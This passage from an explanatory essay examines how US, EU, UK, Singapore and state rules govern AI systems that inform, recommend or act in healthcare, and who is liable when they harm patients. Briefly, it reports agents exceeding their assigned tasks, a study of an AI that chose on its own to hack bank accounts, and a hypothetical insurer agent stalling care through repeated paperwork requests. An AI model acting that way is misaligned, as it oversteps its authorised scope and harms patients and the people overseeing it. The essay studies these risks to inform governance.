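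The fourth condition is the most important for separating advice from action. It depends on the software's intended purpose, so a product could qualify even if doctors rarely check its output, as long as its maker designed it to let them. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the court considered how strongly banks relied on the scores in practice. The same dosing software could therefore be exempt advice under US device law and an automated decision under EU data protection law.

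The first condition affects multimodal systems. According to the FDA (2026), an image that was not taken for a medical purpose can still count as a medical image if software analyses it for one. The agency does not mention pill boxes, but a literal reading would cover the patient's photo. If so, the clinic's software could be exempt when a doctor types "three doses missed" but a regulated device when it gets the same information from a photo, even if it recommends the same dose.

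### The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support

The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised the agency's interpretation of the four conditions. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies what the agency intends to enforce.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers that a specific directive fails the third condition, because it does more than support a professional's judgment. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the program also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection, the FDA will still oversee it as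 a device.

Urgency also matters. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can receive the same leniency, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language that automatically excluded urgent decisions from the exemption. The agency will now consider time pressure and the software's level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. This change is sensible, since evidence is of little use to a doctor who has no time to read it.

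None of this leniency applies to a system that sends its own orders, because such a system no longer gives recommendations to a professional. The exemption also does not cover software for patients.

### What the FDA is considering for systems that act

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency would assess each function by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes several of the FDA's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks as high-risk even though the software only gives information. Forceful advice still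 counts as forceful if the software adds "talk to your doctor."

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices suggests testing whether an agent recognises errors in its tools and stops for a person before an irreversible action. But it proposes no separate framework for agents, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

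The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this because studies before launch are expensive and test only one version of a product. Monitoring can reveal rare harms that an affordable study would miss, but only after they have happened to patients. The approach is therefore easier to defend where harm is likely to be mild, as with skin creams, than where it could be severe, as with blood thinners.

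Companies cannot yet rely on any of these ideas. The FDA says that the paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether existing law would allow the approach. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The public could comment until 19 October. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance only years later.

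### The FDA and Utah's pilots

Utah relaxed its own laws to let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, these laws covered professional licences, scope of practice, professional conduct and prescribing by telehealth. A state cannot waive federal medical device law.

Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A commentary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the system meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance. This reading seems stronger because the software deals directly with patients and can act without a professional, so the exemption for decision support does not fit. The practice-of-medicine argument is plausible when a doctor uses the software, but harder to make when the software replaces the doctor.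 The same question arises for Nolla's system, which also diagnoses.

The FDA's public statements do not resolve the dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story from July, reports that the agency has indicated it will take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. A spokesperson said the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission.

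A regulator that declines to intervene has not found the product safe or exempt. A later administration could enforce the device rules without a change in the law, and Doctronic would then need clearance or a convincing legal defence. For now, patients' protection depends largely on the terms each state negotiates. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

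More limited systems can get federal clearance. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that, according to Innolitics, uses a language model to handle the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath. Because of this design, the agency might not count it as a chatbot. The warfarin clinic could use a similar design, in which a model talks to the patient and a doctor-approved dosing table determines the dose.

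### The UK's 2025 reform

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

The UK's revised rules allow most significant automated decisions, provided that the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender can therefore let software refuse a loan even if the decision falls under none of the EU's three exceptions. The change suits decisions that can be corrected later, but it would do little for a patient who could contest a warfarin dose only after taking it.

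However, the UK kept stricter rules for decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. Such decisions generally require explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis combined with a substantial public interest. A British warfarin clinic would therefore face much the same obstacle as one in the EU.

The Act also addresses formal sign-offs by treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. An organisation judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The test is clearer than the EU's wording, but it sets no minimum review time or error-detection rate. Ministers can also define some cases through further regulations.

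### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary, but it deals with agents more directly than the other rules do. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to require human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones like payments or permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour.

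The framework also recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and auditing whether their oversight works. These measures fit the findings of the experiments on approval better than a bare requirement for a human in the loop does. But an organisation that ignores the advice breaks no law unless another rule covers the same conduct.

### California's rule on insurance denials

US health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may judge medical necessity, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use software in the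 process, but it must use information about the individual patient and cannot rely only on group data.

The ban does not mention approvals. This reflects a difference in risk, because a patient suffers more from a wrong denial than from a wrong approval. (The rule about who may judge medical necessity could still be read to cover both.)

A requirement for a human decision is hard to enforce if the human barely reviews the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. California's law is stronger than a rule requiring only a doctor's signature because the doctor must also consider the patient's records. A 1.2-second review would be good evidence that the doctor had not done so, but an inspector would need the insurer's logs to see how long the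 review took.

### The rules compared

The table shows the main requirements in December 2026. Other laws may apply as well, including ordinary rules on privacy and professional conduct.

| Regime | System informs | System recommends | System acts after approval | System acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, GDPR Article 22** (in force) | No special rule, unless others draw strongly on the output | The recommendation can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it | Article 22 can still apply if the approval is a formality | Significant decisions need a contract, a law or explicit consent, with stricter limits for health data |
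| **EU, AI Act Article 14** (from December 2027 or August 2028, high-risk systems only) | Overseers must understand the output and its limits; some preparatory tools are exempt | They must also be aware of automation bias and able to disregard the advice | They must be able to refuse, reverse or stop an action | The same powers, with oversight that suits the system's autonomy |
| **US device law** (in force) | Exempt if it meets the four conditions | The same, with some leniency for single recommendations | Unclear; a draft order may still count as a recommendation | Outside the exemption, though the FDA has signalled it will not intervene in Utah |
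| **UK data law** (in force) | No special rule | No special rule if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision | Safeguards apply if the approval is not meaningful | Significant decisions need notice, human review and a right to contest, with stricter limits for health data |
| **Singapore's framework** (voluntary) | Mostly outside its focus | Risk assessment if an agent produces the advice | Approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps, with audits of the reviewers | Limited access, testing, monitoring and checkpoints |
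| **California's insurance law** (in force) | Allowed, with conditions on the data used | The same | A professional must judge medical necessity herself | Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity |

### Gaps for agents that take many small actions

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) identifies unclear oversight standards, autonomy thresholds and escalation rules as the main governance gap for medical agents. The gap is widest when each of an agent's actions is minor on its own, because most of the laws above apply to one decision, output or function at a time.

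Suppose the clinic's system schedules blood tests and moves one man's appointment back by three days because other patients seem more urgent. A single postponement hardly affects him, so it probably falls outside Article 22 and its UK replacement. Ten postponements would delay his test by a month. A court might treat them as one decision, since the CJEU said in SCHUFA that a "decision" can include a number of acts that affect a person in many ways. But that case concerned a single score, so it is uncertain whether a court would group separate postponements together.

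A clinic where a doctor approves a plan rather than each decision could comply with the EU's AI Act and still break the GDPR. The doctor may, for example, authorise the system to change doses by up to 10% and never see which patients' doses it changes. Her rule could be part of good oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. But she is hardly involved in the decision about any one patient, so that decision might still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

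Agents can also end up doing regulated work they were not intended for. The AI Act and US device law both classify software largely by its intended purpose. A general office agent with access to the clinic's inbox is not meant to give medical advice, but it might start answering patients' questions about their tablets, much as agents in AuthorizationBench went beyond their tasks. The FDA's discussion paper partly addresses this for chatbots by judging a conversation as it would realistically unfold, because one that starts with information can end with instructions. Regulators could judge an agent's sequences of actions in the same way.

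Even California's firm rule may have a gap. An insurer's AI agent could delay a treatment for weeks by repeatedly asking the doctor for more paperwork, without ever judging whether the treatment was medically necessary.

Regulators could narrow these gaps by requiring organisations to add up the effects of an agent's actions on each person. Someone would then have to review the case when the total passed a limit, such as a one-week delay to a blood test, even if each step had been small.

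## Who is responsible when an AI system's action causes harm?

Suppose the warfarin clinic's system misreads the photo and raises the dose to 6 mg. The patient starts taking his tablets again, and ten days later he has a serious bleed. One company trained the model, another built the dosing product on it, the clinic switched the product on, and a doctor may have approved the order. The patient may want an explanation, compensation or a change in how the clinic works, and he may have to go to a different party for each.

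### One order, five parties

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a 2025 review, suggests that the developer should be liable for errors when a tool works autonomously and the clinic uses it correctly, and that the clinician should be liable when the tool only assists, because she can assess the case herself. This rule is hardest to apply when the system acts after a clinician's approval. A doctor who has 20 seconds and no photo formally makes the decision, but she cannot properly assess the case.

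| | System recommends 6 mg | System orders 6 mg after approval | System orders 6 mg alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weak case, unless it overstated how well the model reads photos | The same | Stronger if it promoted the model for unsupervised medical use |
| Product maker | Did the screen show the photo? | Did the approval screen make the error visible? | Why did the product act on an unreadable photo? |
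| Clinic | Did it train the doctor and give her enough time? | Did it know how many errors its doctors catch? | Why did it let the system change doses, and how would it notice mistakes? |
| Doctor | Strongest case, since she chose the dose | Depends on what she could see and do | Weak case, unless she set the limits or ignored an alert |
| Patient | Weak case, since his photo showed the missed tablets | The same | The same |

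As the system does more, the patient has less of a case against the doctor and more of one against the organisations, but he may find it harder to win. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that he cannot sue a machine, so he must pursue the companies and institutions behind it. The product maker may blame the model, the model's developer may blame the product's design, and both may blame the clinic for not telling them about its new pill boxes.

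### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be blamed even though she had little control over the failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas an operator who absorbs the blame protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps, which made the accident much worse, and early news reports blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that triggered the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that blaming them drew attention away from the people who had designed the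 control room and run the plant.

An approval step can protect a clinic more than its patients if the clinic knows that its doctors catch one wrong order in ten and keeps the step mainly so that somebody signs. People already tend to look to the clinician first. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution (respondents could choose more than one). Holding the clinician responsible is reasonable when a dentist makes the diagnosis herself, but less reasonable when a doctor clicks through 150 orders.

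A clinic has good reason to name someone who is answerable for harm, but that person need not be the doctor who approves the AI system's orders. Without a named person, a patient might face three organisations that blame one another and nobody who knows his case. Defenders of approval can also point out that a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful. The clinic could instead name the manager who decided how many orders each doctor reviews and what the screen shows, since he can change both.

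### Answerable without being at fault

Baum and colleagues, whose method of setting an agent's rules in advance was discussed earlier, propose a way to keep someone answerable without making her a scapegoat. They argue that the person who sets the rules must answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. This means giving the affected people an account. She may justify what happened, offer an excuse, show that the agent did not cause the harm, or apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

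The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to holding people answerable for harms they could not foresee, because they had no chance at the time to respond to the reasons to avoid those harms. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier chance counts too. Someone who sets an AI agent's limits, inspects its work and revises those limits has repeated opportunities to take precautions against a type of harm, even if she cannot predict the particular case.

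Bad luck is one test of this view. Suppose two doctors at different clinics set identical, careful limits on their AI systems, and both systems misread a photo, but only one patient bleeds. Blaming one doctor more than the other seems unfair. On Baum and colleagues' account, both must be ready to defend their limits, and whether either deserves blame depends on how good the limits were. Their view handles this case well because it requires so little of the unlucky doctor. She owes her patient an honest explanation, which most people would expect anyway.

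The argument is harder to apply to unforeseeable harms. A wrong dose is an obvious risk of a dosing system, even if nobody could have predicted that a new plastic lid would make full compartments look empty. A cap on dose changes gives some protection whatever the cause, so it is fair to ask the doctor about her cap. If nobody had reason to consider that kind of harm, there was no precaution to take and the argument fails. Baum and colleagues avoid most such cases by limiting their claim to harms within the person's role, but people will then disagree about what the role covers.

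They also argue that the doctor and the vendor can each be fully responsible for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide. Someone in particular still has to pay compensation, but they leave that as a separate question. If the clinic's managers dictate the limits and a doctor only signs them, holding her responsible for those limits could put her in the crumple zone again.

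### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Companies have tried to avoid paying by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected one such attempt (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out, and the airline refused a refund.

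Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

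The ruling does not bind other courts, and it does not make companies liable for every error. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its system thoroughly might have won. Although the chatbot only gave advice, the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a system that acts, because a customer could in theory have checked the chatbot's answer, whereas the warfarin patient never learns how the system read his photo.

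### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends this to software that reaches the market or enters service after 8 December 2026. A company that sells another firm's system under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and so does an organisation that develops a system for its own use. The warfarin clinic would therefore be liable as a manufacturer if it built the dosing system itself.

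The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. One misread photo may not prove a defect, but he could argue that he was entitled to expect the system to ask for another photo when glare hides the tablets.

Causation could be harder to prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.2% of patients like him have a serious bleed within two weeks on 5 mg, and 0.3% on 6 mg. Only a third of the bleeds on 6 mg are due to the higher dose, so he could not show that the order more likely than not caused his bleed. Under the directive, a court presumes causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect. The company can still try to rebut that presumption with the same figures.

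Several other provisions affect the parties in the table:

- The manufacturer owes the patient no less because a third party also made a mistake, so it cannot use the doctor's careless approval to reduce his compensation.
- It cannot exclude its liability to him by contract.
- The model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, but not if the fault lies in the product's design.
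- A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control.

The last defence means that a company might be morally answerable for an unforeseeable harm, on Baum and colleagues' view, but owe no compensation.

The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses.

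A clinic that only uses a product is not liable as its manufacturer, so a patient who blames the clinic or the doctor has to bring a claim under national law and usually prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for AI liability rules to return, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules because it regulates how companies build and use AI but gives injured people no right to compensation.

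### Injured patients in Utah

Utah waived some of its rules for Doctronic's prescription renewals, but the agreement from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy preserves every legal remedy, including the right to sue, for people the system harms. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service, and requires it to cover claims against the state offices involved. Only the state's licensing division gives up remedies against the company.

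These terms stop the waiver from becoming an immunity, but they do not help patients prove their cases. In a malpractice case, a court compares the doctor's conduct with what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. The agreement does not settle whether a court would hold the software to that standard, compare it with other software or treat it as a product.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

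In the United States, jurors often decide whether a doctor was negligent. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where a cancer patient came to harm. An AI tool had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023.

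| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave a particular dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. By 2023, the difference was 0.42. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed, since they came from different survey companies. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. These doctors also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31).

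People are more likely to blame a professional who disagrees with an AI system when the system is correct. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, some of whom judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

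A doctor who doubts a system's output therefore has a legal reason to approve it. She can cite the software's recommendation in her defense if she approves the 6 mg and it proves wrong, but the patient's lawyer can use the recommendation against her if she refuses a correct increase and he has a stroke. This pressure works against the independent judgment that an approval step is supposed to provide.

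Hospitals can reduce the legal pressure on doctors by having them read scans both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. Nearly 75% said she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the study doesn't show whether the extra reading protects patients.

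All these participants judged short written cases on their own. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together, which could weaken or strengthen the effects.

### When people blame the AI itself

As a system makes more of the choices, people shift blame from its user to the system. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to assign blame when an AI system made money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at an average of 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the averages were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI. Blame hardly changed further when the AI also chose the goal.

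A court cannot make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame it have to reassign that blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

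Even a small shift in blame can matter. Suppose the warfarin patient's damages are $100,000, and jurors move five percentage points of blame to him because his photo had glare on it. Most US states would reduce his compensation by $5,000, but a few would give him nothing, because they bar compensation for any victim who is even slightly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would let victims recover all the compensation they are owed from any party that carelessly deployed or used generative AI. That would help if the blame moved to a user who could not pay, but not if it moved to the patient in one of those few states.

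### Insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the company responsible cannot pay. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained a malpractice policy covering its AI system. But some insurers want to avoid such risks, and in the same month US insurers could start adding optional wording to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. A clinic should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an order that no doctor approved.

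Insurers have good reason to worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year and will almost never see more than 20. If every clinic uses the same model and one faulty update affects them all, it could have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one year. The average number of claims is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve and is likely to charge more or limit its cover.

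### Records for assigning responsibility

Most of the questions in the first table have no answer without records from the day of the order. Four kinds matter most:

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original photo, the INR and the record as the system received them | Whether the system misread a good photo or received a bad one |
| Authority | The limits in force that day, and who set them | Whether the system exceeded its permission or the clinic gave it too much |
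| Checks | Each check, its software version and its result | Whether a safeguard failed, or someone had switched it off |
| Approver's view | What the screen showed, what the doctor opened and how long she had | Whether she could reasonably have caught the error |

The record of what the approver saw is the easiest to overlook. A log that contains only "approved by Dr Smith, 10:42" is evidence against the doctor and nobody else. If the clinic also kept a copy of her screen, it might show the words "all doses taken" and no photo, which would shift much of the blame to whoever designed the screen. It might instead show a clear photo of untouched tablets, which would strengthen the case against her. If she recorded her own assessment before seeing the proposed dose, the clinic should keep that too.

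Records helped decide the Air Canada case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Rivers rejected the airline's contract defence because it never produced the terms it relied on, and accepted Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare because the airline offered no evidence of what that fare would have been.

The EU directive goes further and requires courts to presume a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. But this applies only to evidence the company has, so a vendor could benefit from never recording what the doctor saw. The clinic's contract should require the vendor to make these records. The clinic should also keep its own copy, because the vendor may be its opponent in a dispute over the bleed.
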